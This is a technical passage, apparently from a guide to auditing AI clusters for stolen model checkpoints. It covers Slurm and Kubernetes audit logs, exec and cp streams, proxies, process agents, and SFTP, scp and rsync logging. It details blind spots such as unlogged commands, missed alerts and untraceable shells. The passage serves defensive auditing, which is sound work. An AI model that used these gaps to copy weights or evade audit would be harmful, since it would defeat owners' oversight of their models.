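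Slurm 26.05, which Garey (2026) announced on 26 May, solves the problem with two new settings, `PurgeJobScriptAfter` and `PurgeJobEnvAfter`. An owner can now keep job records for years and scripts for a shorter time. Nielsen recommends starting with a long period, such as 2,000 days, and reducing it gradually, so that the first deletion doesn't overload the database. Slurm also splits deletions into batches of 50,000 rows by default.

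Nielsen's one-week retention period suits a help desk, but an owner may not discover the theft of a checkpoint until months later. The owner can set Slurm to save job scripts in archive files when it deletes them from the database. According to the manual for Slurm's database daemon, this archiving is off by default and the default directory is `/tmp`. Many Linux systems clear `/tmp` automatically, so a permanent directory on another machine would be a much better place for evidence.

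### The file that the script calls

The engineer's `eval.sh` might have just three lines:

```
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --gpus=8
srun python /shared/eval/run.py --model /checkpoints/run7
```

With `job_script` on, Slurm keeps all three. An auditor can see which Python file the job was meant to run and which checkpoint it was meant to load. But what the job did with the checkpoint depends on `run.py`, and Slurm stores only that file's path. The archive would look the same whether the program computed a test score or copied the weights to another directory.

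The delay between submission and execution makes this worse. slurmctld saved its copy of `eval.sh` at 4 p.m., when the engineer submitted it, but Python doesn't read `run.py` until 2 a.m. If a colleague fixes a bug in `run.py` at 9 p.m., the job runs the new version, which the engineer may never have read. If the colleague makes the change at 9 a.m. the next morning instead, an auditor who opens the file that afternoon will see code the job never ran. On a shared filesystem where people edit code all day, both will happen often, without any bad intent.

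A single job can run two versions of `run.py`. After a node fails, Slurm can requeue and restart the job, and a mode introduced in version 25.11 does this at the highest priority. The second run uses the script that slurmctld saved but reads `run.py` again, including any changes made since the first run.

The hashes of stored scripts don't identify the code those scripts call. If 500 jobs point to the same copy of `eval.sh`, an auditor knows that they all used the same three-line script, but the jobs may have run dozens of versions of the `run.py` it calls. `run.py` probably also imports other files, including the team's own modules and installed packages.

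For a small program, the simplest remedy is to submit the Python file itself. `sbatch` accepts a script for any interpreter named in the script's first line, so `run.py` could be the batch script and Slurm would archive its full text, but not the modules it imports. Larger projects have three better options.

**Commit identifiers.** If the team keeps its code in a version control system such as Git, the job can print the identifier of the current commit when it starts. This takes very little effort and covers the whole repository, including the imported modules. However, a job could print a false identifier, and engineers often run code that they have changed but not yet committed. The job should therefore report whether there are uncommitted changes, and preferably save them. The team must also keep the repository's history, or it will eventually be unable to retrieve the code from the identifier.

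An administrator's prolog script can hash `run.py` on the compute node just before the job starts and send the result to a central log. This doesn't require the user's cooperation, and it covers uncommitted changes. But a hash can only confirm or rule out a file that the auditor already has, so the prolog should also save a copy of the code. The prolog can easily find `run.py` in the three-line script, but it's harder to identify the files that `run.py` imports or opens through paths built at runtime. Someone could also change the file after it is hashed but before Python starts.

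Hashing the checkpoint in the same prolog would be slow. At 2 GB a second, a 1 TB checkpoint would take more than eight minutes, leaving eight GPUs idle.

**Read-only images.** The team can package the code and its libraries in a container image or a compressed filesystem, and have the job mount it read-only. If the log includes the image's hash and the owner keeps the image, an auditor can later examine the exact code available to the job. This is the strongest of the three options because the code cannot change while the job is queued or between runs, provided the job refers to the image by its hash and not by a name that someone can reassign. It is also the most work for engineers, who have to build a new image for every small change. The protection covers only files inside the image, so if `run.py` loads a configuration file from shared storage, that file can still change.

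Commit identifiers, with a prolog to catch uncommitted work, are a sensible minimum for everyday research. Images take more effort but are worth it for jobs that can read the most valuable checkpoints.

### Job steps and their limits

The third line of `eval.sh` uses `srun`, so Slurm creates a job step with its own accounting record, which includes that line. If the engineer had written `python` without `srun`, the program would have run in the batch step, which Slurm creates for the script, and its command would appear only in the stored script. Step records are most useful when the script calls another script, because the archive doesn't contain the inner script, but any `srun` commands in it leave step records.

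Administrators can limit how many steps the database records for each job with the `max_step_records` setting. If the limit is 1,000 and a job runs 5,000 steps, 4,000 of them will have no record of their own. The batch step, interactive steps and the step for processes that enter a job from outside don't count towards the limit. A limit protects the database from jobs with huge numbers of tiny steps, but auditors need to know about it because an incomplete list of steps looks complete.

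Before Slurm 26.05, a user who wanted to queue hundreds of steps inside one job had to leave hundreds of `srun` processes waiting in the background. Wickberg's *Slurm release candidate version 26.05.0rc1 is available for testing* describes a new option, `srun --async`, which hands the step to a step manager inside the job. The manager queues the step and launches it later.

Asynchronous steps repeat on a small scale what `sbatch` does on the login node. An ordinary step's processes also descend from slurmstepd rather than `srun`, but `srun` normally runs until the step ends, so an auditor with a process log can match the two by time. With an asynchronous step, the request may come long before the work, so the step's accounting record matters more and a low `max_step_records` does more harm. Wickberg's announcement doesn't mention how accounting treats asynchronous steps. Because the step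 manager runs on a compute node, slurmctld's request log probably won't include every launch. Owners who plan to allow the option should run a few such steps and check what `sacct` returns.

### Traffic counters for each job

Slurm has plugins that can estimate how much data a job moved. One reads the counters of InfiniBand devices, the fast network adapters that link nodes in many clusters. Another reads the standard Linux counters for network interfaces that the administrator chooses. A third covers Lustre, a shared filesystem common on large clusters. All three are off by default. An administrator must enable the plugin and add the matching resource, such as `fs/lustre`, to the list that the accounting database tracks.

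The plugins measure the whole node. According to Slurm's manual, the figures reflect a job's real traffic only when the job has exclusive use of the node. If job 48213 has its nodes to itself and loads an 800 GB checkpoint from Lustre once, its record should show about 800 GB of reads, plus whatever else the job and the system read. If another user's job runs on the same node at the same time, Slurm cannot divide the traffic between them, and either job's figure could include the other's data.

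Large training runs usually have whole nodes, so their figures are fairly dependable. But a job that only copies files needs one or two processor cores and often shares a node with other jobs, so the counters are least reliable for the jobs an auditor would most like to measure. An owner could send such jobs to nodes that run only one job at a time, but this would leave most of each node idle. Slurm 26.05 also added a field to the accounting record that shows whether a job asked for exclusive use or agreed to share, which helps an auditor decide whether to trust the figures.

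Reading 800 GB is not suspicious in itself, because an evaluation job is supposed to read the whole checkpoint, and so is a training run that resumes after a failure. Large writes from a job that should only produce a table of scores would deserve more attention. Traffic between GPUs usually travels over InfiniBand, while connections to the internet usually use Ethernet, so the Ethernet counters are more useful for detecting data leaving the cluster.

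Slurm can also save samples during the job, in a file for each job or in InfluxDB, a database for measurements over time. Slurm's *Changes in 26.05.0rc1* lists an option to label the InfluxDB samples with the user and a job identifier that Slurm never reuses. A graph of these samples could show that job 48213 read the checkpoint in its first ten minutes and wrote a similar amount an hour later, which would be a good reason to look for a copy. Like the totals, the samples depend on exclusive nodes.

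## Kubernetes jobs and commands run inside containers

Many AI clusters run on Kubernetes, either instead of Slurm or beside it. Kubernetes starts programs in containers, which are groups of processes with their own filesystem, unpacked from a ready-made image. Users describe the work in a file and send it to a central service called the API server, usually with the command-line tool `kubectl`. An engineer can do this from a laptop without logging in to any machine in the cluster, so there is no terminal session to record. If the engineer runs `kubectl` on a recorded login node, the recording contains `kubectl create -f train.yaml` and the reply `job.batch/train-run8 created`.

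After that, the work runs on other machines, as it does with Slurm. But Kubernetes loses the user's name within seconds, while Slurm keeps it with the job until the job ends.

### From the request to the container

Suppose `train.yaml` describes a Job, the Kubernetes object for work that runs to completion. The Job requests eight GPUs to continue training from the checkpoint in `/checkpoints/run7`.

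1. `kubectl` sends the Job to the API server over HTTPS. The API server authenticates the engineer, checks permissions and stores the Job in the cluster's database.
2. The Job controller, a background program that watches for new Jobs, asks the API server to create a pod. A pod is one or more containers that run together on one node. The controller makes this request with its own service account, an identity for software, which is normally `system:serviceaccount:kube-system:job-controller`.
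3. The scheduler assigns the pod to a node with eight free GPUs. The pod may wait hours for one.
4. The kubelet, an agent on every node, sees the new pod and tells the node's container runtime to fetch the image and start the container.
5. The runtime starts Python inside the container, with no terminal.

At step 2, the controller's service account replaces the engineer's name, because a Job has no field for the person who created it. The training process doesn't identify the engineer either, because it runs under whatever user ID the image or the Job sets, often root. An auditor who starts from the pod has to follow its reference to the Job, then search the API server's audit log, if the owner kept one, for the request that created the Job and the name of the person who sent it.

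Other software can add steps between the person and the pod. A CronJob creates Jobs on a schedule, so even the request for each Job comes from a controller. Training operators, which set up jobs across many nodes, accept a custom object such as a PyTorchJob and create the pods themselves, so the user's name appears only in the request for that object.

The records an auditor needs depend on how Slurm and Kubernetes are connected. If Slurm's node daemons run inside long-lived pods, a batch job creates no Kubernetes object, and the user's name is in Slurm's accounting records. For the external jobs that Jacobsen describes, Kubernetes starts the processes, so the auditor needs the Kubernetes audit log to find the command.

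### The API server's audit log

The API server can log every request it receives, from people and from the cluster's own components. It logs nothing until an administrator gives it a policy file, according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the project's guide to the feature. The policy is a list of rules. The API server compares each request with the rules in order, and the first match sets one of four levels:

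- **None** keeps nothing.
- **Metadata** keeps the user, the time, the verb (such as "create" or "get") and the object's name.
- **Request** also keeps the body of the request.
- **RequestResponse** also keeps the body of the response.

The API server can write an audit event at several stages of a request. RequestReceived marks the request's arrival and ResponseComplete marks its end. ResponseStarted comes between them, only for long-running requests, and Panic marks a crash in the server's code. To record that a Job was created, the ResponseComplete event is enough because it includes the result.

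The level that an owner needs depends on which details an auditor will look for:

| Detail | Where it appears | Lowest sufficient level |
|---|---|---|
| The user, the time and the Job's name | The request to create the Job | Metadata |
| The image, command and arguments | The body of that request | Request |
| The Job's unique ID, which its pods refer to | The response to that request | RequestResponse |
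| Containers or settings that the cluster added to the pod | The response when the controller creates the pod | RequestResponse |
| A script mounted from a ConfigMap | The body of the request that created or changed the ConfigMap | Request, for ConfigMaps |
| A script on shared storage | Nowhere in this log | No level is enough |

A ConfigMap holds small text files, and mounting one is a common way to give a container a script. The request that creates the Job contains the ConfigMap's name but not the script. If a colleague edits the ConfigMap while the pod waits for GPUs, the job runs the new version, much as a Slurm job reads the latest `run.py`. With a ConfigMap, the audit log can contain every version if the audit policy keeps the bodies. Teams can also mark a ConfigMap as immutable and create a new one for each change.

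The last two RequestResponse rows matter because the request body can differ from the object the API server creates. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, the reference for the log's fields, explains that the API server logs the request body before it fills in defaults or applies the cluster's admission rules, which might replace the image or add a second container. The controller's request also usually lacks the pod's final name, because the API server generates it.

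#### A short policy and one event

This policy keeps full bodies for jobs and pods in one namespace, which is a named section of the cluster, and keeps the text of its ConfigMaps:

```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]
rules:
- level: Metadata
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["secrets"]
- level: RequestResponse
  namespaces: ["research"]
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch"]
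  resources:
  - group: "batch"
    resources: ["jobs", "cronjobs"]
  - group: ""
    resources: ["pods"]
- level: Request
  namespaces: ["research"]
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch"]
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["configmaps"]
- level: Metadata
```

The final rule applies to everything else. It would also cover secrets, but they have a separate rule at the top so that they stay protected if someone later adds a broader rule below it. If the cluster has a training operator, the second rule needs to include the operator's custom objects.

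For the engineer's Job, the API server would write an event like this one, which leaves out most of the fields:

```json
{
  "level": "RequestResponse",
  "auditID": "5b0c2f6e-91d4-4a57-8f3e-2c7d10a9e644",
  "stage": "ResponseComplete",
  "requestURI": "/apis/batch/v1/namespaces/research/jobs",
  "verb": "create",
  "user": {"username": "dana@example.org"},
  "sourceIPs": ["10.20.0.14"],
  "objectRef": {"resource": "jobs", "namespace": "research",
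                "name": "train-run8"},
  "responseStatus": {"code": 201},
  "requestObject": {"spec": {"template": {"spec": {
    "containers": [{
      "image": "registry.example.org/train:stable",
      "command": ["python", "/scripts/train.py"],
      "args": ["--resume", "/checkpoints/run7"]}],
    "volumes": [{"configMap": {"name": "train-scripts"}}]}}}},
  "responseObject": {"metadata": {
    "uid": "e2a7c9d0-3b18-4c66-a5f1-7790bd42c1e3"}},
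  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-12-01T16:00:03.214518Z"
}
```

An auditor can see who requested the job, what it was meant to run and which checkpoint it was meant to load. The text of `train.py` is in a separate event, for the ConfigMap `train-scripts`. If `sourceIPs` lists several addresses, the client could have made up all but the last.

The sample policy in Kubernetes' guide would keep less of this. It logs pods at RequestResponse, but Jobs belong to the `batch` group, which only the final Metadata rule matches. The event with the engineer's name would therefore omit the command, which would appear only in the pod event under the controller's name. The sample also logs ConfigMaps outside the system namespace at Metadata, so the script would be missing. An owner who copied the sample should check how it treats Jobs.

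#### Why not keep every body

Kubernetes stores passwords and access tokens in objects called Secrets. Their values are encoded, not encrypted, so anyone who sees them can decode them. If the audit policy logged Secrets at the Request level, creating one would copy its value into the log. At the RequestResponse level, the value would also be copied each time a program read the Secret. Anyone with access to the log could then use the credentials. The Metadata level leaves out the values but still records who accessed which Secret and when.

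Other objects can contain credentials too. GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* warns that a pod's body includes any environment values written directly into it, so a model-repository token in `train.yaml` would end up in the log. If the Job refers to a Secret by name, the body contains only the name. ConfigMaps should not hold credentials, but people put them there, so an owner who logs ConfigMap bodies should restrict access to the log.

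Logging full bodies also takes up a lot of space. In *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness*, Franzil, Armani and colleagues (2025) ran 238 kinds of action on a three-node test cluster. Creating a Deployment, the object for long-running services, produced one log line of about 4,700 characters and on average 16 more of similar size from the cluster's own components, or roughly 80 KB for one user action. Deleting three namespaces produced 408 lines. A Job passes through fewer controllers than a Deployment, so it probably produces fewer lines, though a job with hundreds of pods will produce many.

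The missing links between log lines are a bigger problem than the log's size. Most of the extra lines don't refer to the user's original request, and some could have come from any of several actions. Franzil and colleagues built a tool that groups related lines using fixed rules and machine learning. An auditor who already knows which Job to look for can usually search for its name and unique ID instead.

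#### When events go missing

By default, the API server writes each event to a local file before it responds to the user. It can also send events over HTTP to another service, which is a better place to keep evidence, but it sends them in batches. If events arrive faster than the API server can send them and its buffer of 10,000 fills up, it drops the rest. The counter `apiserver_audit_error_total` shows how many it has dropped, and an owner should set an alert on it.

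A stricter mode, `blocking-strict`, rejects a request if the API server can't log it at the RequestReceived stage. The policy above omits that stage to halve the number of events, so strict mode would add no protection. An owner who wants it has to keep RequestReceived, at least for the most sensitive requests.

### Exec, attach, port-forward and cp

`kubectl` can also run commands in a container that is already running. Engineers often do this to inspect a stuck training run. If Dana runs `kubectl exec -it train-run8-x7k2p -- bash`, `kubectl` sends an ordinary HTTP request whose URL includes the pod's name and `command=bash`. The API server replies with the status "101 Switching Protocols". From then on, the connection carries a stream containing keystrokes, output, changes of window size and the exit code (Kubernetes, 2024).

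The audit log covers the opening request and nothing inside the stream. If Dana types `cp -r /checkpoints/run7 /scratch` in the shell, the log still contains only `bash`. What an auditor learns from the opening request varies with the command:

| `kubectl` command | What it does | What the audit event holds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exec` | Starts a new process in a running container | The user, pod and initial command | Later commands, all output, the exit code |
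| `attach` | Connects to the container's main process | The user and pod | Everything typed and displayed |
| `port-forward` | Carries network connections to a port in the pod | The user and pod | The port, the number of connections, the data |
| `cp` | Runs `tar` in the container through `exec` | For a download, the `tar` command and the path; for an upload, the destination directory | The files' contents and, for a directory, the list of files |

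Metadata level is enough to record the initial `exec` command, because the command is part of the request's address, which every event includes. A password in that command is therefore logged at every level except None. The address is URL-encoded, so a search for a command containing spaces or slashes may fail unless the tool decodes the text first. Elastic's detection rule *Kubernetes Pod Exec with Curl or Wget to HTTPS* decodes the address before it looks for download commands.

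`kubectl cp` gives an auditor the most information. A download of the checkpoint directory appears in the audit log as an exec request for `tar` with the path `/checkpoints/run7`. The log doesn't include the number of bytes, but the API server normally writes a ResponseStarted event when the stream opens and a ResponseComplete event when it closes, so an auditor can work out how long it was open. A `tar` stream that stayed open for three hours deserves more attention than one that closed in two seconds.

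A single `port-forward` request can serve any number of later connections, each with its own streams inside the original connection. The sample request in *KEP-4006*, a Kubernetes design document for the streaming commands, includes the pod's name but not the port. From that request alone, an auditor couldn't tell whether an engineer had opened a training dashboard or a file server running in the same pod.

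#### WebSockets changed the verb

`kubectl` used to stream over SPDY, a protocol its designers have since abandoned. It has used WebSockets by default since version 1.30 for `exec`, `attach` and `cp`, and since 1.31 for `port-forward`. SPDY clients opened the connection with a POST request, but the WebSocket standard requires a GET. As a result, `kubectl exec` now appears in the audit log with the verb "get" instead of "create".

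Older alerts can miss these events. A previous version of Elastic's *Kubernetes User Exec into Pod* rule matched only "create", while the current one matches both "create" and "get". Both are still necessary because `kubectl` falls back to SPDY if the WebSocket connection fails, and older clients still send POST requests. The current rule also matches only the ResponseComplete stage, so if a shell stays open all afternoon, the alert should arrive only when it closes. Matching ResponseStarted would alert the owner sooner.

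Many clusters give people a read-only role that allows "get" but not "create", and the change to WebSockets also made that role enough to run commands in containers. Since version 1.35, the API server by default also requires permission to "create" before it opens the stream. When investigating an incident on an older version, an auditor shouldn't rule out that someone with a read-only role used `exec`.

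Version 1.36 extended WebSockets from the API server to the kubelet. The request still passes through the API server, so it produces an audit event. The developers plan to make WebSockets and the extra permission check permanent in version 1.38, scheduled for 16 December 2026.

### What a proxy adds

A proxy in front of the API server can record the stream. Teleport saves the terminal output of `kubectl exec` sessions, and staff can replay it like an SSH session. It always records on the machine that runs its Kubernetes service, not inside the container. This is an advantage over tlog on a login node, because root access in the container doesn't give a user access to the recorder.

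Teleport's recording has the same limits for Kubernetes as for SSH, so if Dana runs `kubectl exec train-run8-x7k2p -- ls /checkpoints` without asking for a terminal, Teleport has no terminal output to save. It may not log the command either, because its list of events describes the "exec" event only for SSH. An owner should run such a command through the proxy and check the log.

The API server still logs an event with the user, the pod and the full initial command. The event doesn't include the output of `ls`, and it doesn't show whether the command succeeded, because the exit code was in the stream. `kubectl cp` also runs without a terminal, so Teleport has nothing to replay after someone downloads a checkpoint. The `tar` command in the audit log is better evidence of the download.

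Tailscale's Kubernetes proxy records the command, its output and its error messages. Like the company's SSH recorder, it doesn't record keystrokes. Tailscale has deprecated the feature and plans to end support for existing users in August 2027. Adyen, a payments company, wrote an open-source `kubectl` plugin, *kubectl-rexec*, because `kubectl exec` left no audit trail of what people did inside the container. The plugin handles only WebSocket streams.

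A proxy can also change the name in the audit log. Proxies often connect with their own account and impersonate the user, so the event lists the proxy's account under `user` and the person's name under `impersonatedUser`. A search for Dana has to include both fields. The recordings are complete only if people cannot reach the API server directly, which the owner can enforce with network rules.

### Container logs, image digests and process events

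Suppose the owner suspects `train-run8` copied weights it should only have read. The audit log shows what the engineer asked Kubernetes to run, but not what the program did. Three other records can help.

The container's output log holds what the program prints. Training programs usually print a lot, often including the path of each checkpoint they load or save, so the log is the easiest place to start. But a program can copy a file without printing anything. The log also omits the output of an `exec` command, which goes only to the user who ran it. With `attach`, the log includes the main process's output but not what the user types.

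By default, the kubelet keeps only about 50 MB of these logs per container, in five files, and Kubernetes removes them when someone deletes the pod. A training run that prints for weeks would lose the logs from its first days while still running. Owners therefore need to copy the logs to central storage as the program writes them.

An image digest is a hash that identifies one exact image, so it shows what code was available to run. The engineer's Job names the image `train:stable`, but "stable" is a tag, and anyone with permission can point it at a different image later. If the Job names the image by digest, the audit event permanently identifies the image's contents. If it uses a tag, the pod's status still includes the digest of the image that the kubelet started. That status is deleted with the pod, and the policy above records only metadata for updates to `pods/status`, so the owner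 would need another tool to collect the digests.

As with Slurm jobs, the owner also has to keep a copy of each image, and the image may not contain all of the code. In the example, `train.py` comes from a ConfigMap, outside the image. Recent versions of Kubernetes can also mount a second image as a volume. MetalBear, which makes development tools for Kubernetes, recommends this for AI work because one application image can then serve many purposes. An auditor would also need the digest of every mounted image. Even with every digest, the auditor couldn't tell which parts of the code ran.

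Agents such as Falco and Tetragon can report a runtime process event for each program that starts in a container. They work in the node's kernel, much like Teleport's kernel-assisted recording. Teleport's guide describes that feature only for SSH, so a Kubernetes cluster normally needs a separate agent. If `train.py` started `cp` or `rsync`, the event would include the program and its arguments. A copy made within Python would show up only if the agent also records opened files.

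Owners should keep events as well as alerts, because alert rules can miss some shells. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* explains that Falco's rule for shells in containers requires the shell to have a terminal. This avoids false alarms from the many containers that start their program through a shell, but the rule produces no alert for a shell started through `exec` without a terminal. NERSC found that intruders often used shells without a terminal over SSH.

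#### Linking a process to a person

Process events name the pod and the container, but not the user. For the job's own processes, an auditor can trace the pod to the Job and its creator. Commands that people run with `exec` are harder to trace to a user. Kubernetes' *KEP-6035*, a proposal from April 2026, explains why. The API server forwards the exec request to the kubelet with the API server's own credentials. The kubelet then sends the container runtime a message with only six fields, such as the command and whether it needs a terminal, and none of them identifies the user or the original request.

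If only one person had a stream open when `cp` ran, the auditor can match the two logs by time. If Dana and a colleague both had shells open in `train-run8-x7k2p`, neither log shows which of them ran the command. A Teleport recording would show who ran it if the command appeared on one of their screens.

The proposal would pass the request's audit ID to the new process as an environment variable. An agent could attach this ID to every later event from that process and its descendants, and the auditor could look it up in the audit log. A program in the session could change the variable, so the proposal treats it only as a hint. The proposal wouldn't cover `attach`, which doesn't start a new process. The feature would be off by default in its first release, and container runtimes would have to support it.

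An owner can ask engineers to use `kubectl debug`, which adds a temporary container to the pod. If each engineer works only in their own temporary container, each person's process events have a different container ID, and the audit log shows who created each container.

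## File transfers with scp, SFTP and rsync

A download with `kubectl cp` leaves a `tar` command and a path in the API server's audit log. The same download over SSH leaves neither in OpenSSH's default log. Suppose Dana copies `/checkpoints/run7/model.ckpt`, a single file of 140 GB, from the login node to a laptop. Whichever tool Dana uses, the SSH server writes roughly these two lines:

```
sshd-session[41200]: Accepted publickey for dana from 10.20.0.14 port 51544 ssh2: ED25519 SHA256:...
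sshd-session[41207]: Disconnected from user dana 10.20.0.14 port 51544
```

An auditor gets the user, the address and the length of the connection. At 1 Gbit/s the copy takes about 19 minutes, but 19 minutes of typing in a shell would produce the same two lines. How much more an owner can log depends on the tool, because each one sends the server a different request:

| Tool | What the server receives first | What follows on the channel |
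|---|---|---|
| SFTP and current `scp` | A subsystem request for "sftp" | Separate open, read, write and close requests for each file |
| `scp` in its older mode | An exec request for `scp -f` or `scp -t` | A short header for each file, then its bytes |
| `rsync` over SSH | An exec request for `rsync --server` | rsync's own protocol, between two rsync processes |

### SFTP and current scp

When Dana's client asks for the "sftp" subsystem, the SSH server starts a program called `sftp-server` or runs its built-in equivalent, `internal-sftp`. The download then goes like this:

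1. The client sends an open request with the file's path. The server opens the file and returns a handle, a short identifier for it.
2. The client sends read requests, each with the handle, a position in the file and a length. The server replies with the data.
3. The client sends a close request.

An upload works the same way, but with write requests. According to OpenBSD's *scp(1)* manual page, `scp` has used the SFTP protocol by default since OpenSSH 9.0 (April 2022). A current `scp` therefore leaves the same kind of log as an SFTP client.

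By default, that log contains only errors. OpenBSD's *sftp-server(8)* describes an option, `-l INFO`, that makes the server log what it does for the client. An administrator adds it to one line of the SSH server's configuration (the program's path varies between systems):

```
Subsystem sftp /usr/libexec/openssh/sftp-server -l INFO
```

For Dana's copy, the log would then contain these lines, with the wording from the source code, Friedl's *sftp-server.c* (2024):

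```
sftp-server[41215]: session opened for local user dana from [10.20.0.14]
sftp-server[41215]: open "/checkpoints/run7/model.ckpt" flags READ mode 0666
sftp-server[41215]: close "/checkpoints/run7/model.ckpt" bytes read 140000000000 written 0
sftp-server[41215]: session closed for local user dana from [10.20.0.14]
```

This is a good record to get from adding one option, but it has no hash or other evidence of the file's contents, and it doesn't show where Dana saved the copy.

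#### Reading the SFTP log

"Read" and "written" describe what the server did, so a download counts as bytes read. The server logs the "open" line before it tries to open the file, so that line alone doesn't prove Dana got access. If the attempt fails, a line such as "sent status Permission denied" follows, and the file has no "close" line.

If the connection drops during a transfer, the server normally logs a "forced close" with the number of bytes transferred so far. Suppose Dana is copying a 140 GB file, loses the connection after 90 GB and later resumes with SFTP. The log will show a forced close at about 90 GB and, in another session, an ordinary close at about 50 GB. An auditor who looks only for a 140 GB transfer would miss the copy.

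The byte count also doesn't prove that the client received every part of the file. SSH, a company with its own SFTP server, notes in its manual that the close message gives the sum of all reads since the file was opened. OpenSSH counts the same way, so a client that read half of a file twice would produce the same total as one that read the whole file once. The DEBUG level adds the position and length of each read, but Dana's copy would produce about 8.5 million log lines at 32 KB per request, which OpenBSD gives as the default.

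SFTP can also copy a file from one place on the server to another without sending the data to the client. Friedl's code adds those bytes to the same counters it uses for uploads and downloads, so the source file's "close" line looks the same as one for a download. However, a copy also leaves a "close" line for a second file in the same session, with as many bytes written as were read from the source. The copy request itself is logged only at the DEBUG level. An auditor should look for that second file before reporting that a checkpoint left the cluster.

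The server logs renames and new links at INFO, so an auditor can follow a file that a client uploads under a temporary name. However, it logs the path as the client sent it, so if that path is a symbolic link, the log doesn't include the name of the target file.

#### The missing address

The "close" line doesn't include the user or client address, so an auditor has to find them in the "session opened" line with the same process ID, which can be awkward on a busy server. Kiehl (2026), in *[RFC] Add xferlog line for each file transmitted*, told OpenSSH's developers that some clients stay connected and wait for new files, so the opening line may be several days old. Kiehl's modified server writes an extra line for each file with the address, user, path, size and direction, and Kiehl asked the developers to adopt the change.

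That may take a while. Later the same month, Miller told another contributor in *sftp-server* (2026) that the developers had almost no time for new features because they were receiving so many vulnerability reports, most of them generated by language models. The release notes for OpenSSH 10.4 and Miller's announcement of 10.5 in August don't mention Kiehl's change. Owners who apply the patch themselves should check the direction letter, because it marks uploads "o", which stands for outgoing, meaning a download, in the FTP log format it imitates. For most owners, it's simpler to have their log software join the lines by machine and process ID.

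#### Settings that silently stop the log

Many owners confine SFTP users to one directory with a chroot, which makes that directory look like the root of the filesystem. On some systems, `sftp-server` can't write to the system log from inside a chroot unless the administrator creates a logging socket there.

Until July 2026, the server ignored everything after the ninth argument on the `internal-sftp` command line, according to the release notes for version 10.4 (OpenSSH, 2026). An administrator who put `-l INFO` at the end of a long line would have got the default log level without warning. Here too, a lack of log entries looks like a lack of transfers, so it's worth copying a test file after every configuration change.

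### scp in its older mode

The client chooses which protocol `scp` uses, so upgrading the server doesn't stop clients from using the older one. Clients from before the switch still use it, and so do current clients run with the `-O` option. OpenSSH (2026) fixed a bug in `scp`'s older protocol mode in April, in version 10.3.

In the older mode, Dana's download reaches the server as an exec request for `scp -f /checkpoints/run7/model.ckpt`. The `scp` process on the server then sends a header with the file's permissions, size and name, followed by 140 GB of data. The header is in the same stream as the data, so software must interpret the stream to log the name and size from the header. For an upload, the exec request uses `-t` and gives the destination.

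OpenSSH doesn't log the command either. A comment in Debian's *session.c*, part of the SSH server's source code, explains that the developers leave it out for privacy. Raising the SSH server's own log level to VERBOSE adds a line for each session, but for an exec request the line contains only the word "command":

```
sshd-session[41207]: Starting session: command for dana from 10.20.0.14 port 51544 id 0
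```

For an SFTP session, the same line contains "subsystem 'sftp'". At the VERBOSE log level, an auditor can therefore tell an SFTP session from an exec command, but can't tell an `scp` copy from `ls`.

NERSC's modified server logs the command, and Teleport records it in "exec" events. A process log on the login node can also capture it. With ordinary OpenSSH, an administrator can configure a forced command, a program that the server runs in place of whatever the user requested. The server passes the original command to that program in the variable `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`, so a small wrapper can log it and then run it. The wrapper also has to handle shells and SFTP, because the server sends those through it, and a mistake could lock every user out.

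If the command were logged, an auditor would have the user, path and direction of Dana's copy, but not its size or whether it finished. The path may also contain a wildcard, which `scp` leaves to the user's shell on the server to expand. The log would then show only `/checkpoints/run7/*`, and an auditor would have to know what the directory contained at the time to work out which files were requested.

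Owners of Red Hat systems can turn off the older protocol. According to ManKier's *scp*, if the file `/etc/ssh/disable_scp` exists and everyone can read it, `scp` exits whenever it would use that protocol, including when a remote client starts it. OpenBSD's manual doesn't mention this file, so it may not work on other systems. Turning the protocol off moves users to SFTP, which leaves better logs. The main drawback is that people with very old clients have to upgrade.

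### rsync over SSH

rsync keeps two copies of a directory in step and sends only what has changed. rsync's manual calls the local side the client and the remote side the server, and warns readers not to confuse a server with a daemon. A daemon is a permanent service that accepts connections. Over SSH, the server is normally a second rsync process that the client starts with an exec request and that exits when the copy is done.

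If Dana types `rsync -a login01:/checkpoints/run7/ run7/` on the laptop, the login node receives a command like this:

```
rsync --server --sender -logDtpre.iLsfxCIvu . /checkpoints/run7/
```

The string of letters encodes Dana's options and the features the client supports. `--sender` means the server will send files, so this is a download. An upload command lacks `--sender`.

As with older `scp`, OpenSSH doesn't log this command unless the owner arranges it. Even then, the command names a directory and no files. The rsync process on the server sends a list of the directory's files to the client, which by default compares sizes and modification times and requests only the files that differ. If `run7` holds 30 files and the laptop already has 29 of them, rsync transfers one, but the command is the same as if it had transferred all 30. rsync also sends any patterns for excluding files through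 its protocol instead of in the command, and some configurations send the path that way too.

#### Why the byte counts differ

rsync can also send part of a file. Suppose Dana's connection drops after 90 GB, the client keeps the partial file, and Dana runs the command again:

1. The client divides its 90 GB into blocks and sends the server checksums of each block.
2. The server reads its own 140 GB file and looks for blocks with matching checksums, at any position.
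3. It sends the data that had no match, about 50 GB, along with short references to the blocks that the client already has.
4. The client assembles the complete file and checks it against a checksum of the whole.

In this second run, the server reads the whole 140 GB file from storage, but only about 50 GB crosses the network, and compression would reduce that further. An auditor who compares network traffic with file sizes on disk may therefore find no match.

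#### The daemon's log

An rsync daemon can log every file it transfers. With the default format, an entry for Dana's checkpoint would look like this:

```
2026/12/01 16:24:10 [5120] send laptop.example.org [10.20.0.14] checkpoints (dana) run7/model.ckpt 140000000000
```

The rsync daemon's log entry gives the direction of the transfer, the client's name and address, the daemon's name for the shared directory, the user if the daemon requires a login, and the file's name and size. The size is that of the file, not the number of bytes sent, but an administrator can add that number to the log format, along with a checksum of the file if rsync has calculated one.

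None of this applies to Dana's copy, because an rsync process started by an ordinary SSH command doesn't read the daemon's configuration or write to its log. The old mailing-list post *remote logging non-daemon mode* describes an administrator who moved backups from a daemon to rsync over SSH for security reasons and then no longer got a combined log of all the backups.

The administrator then tried to have each client request a log from the remote rsync, but the transfers failed with a protocol error. Current versions of rsync support such requests with the `--log-file` option. The log helps with troubleshooting but is weak evidence, because the user decides whether to request it, and the user's own account writes the file and can change it.

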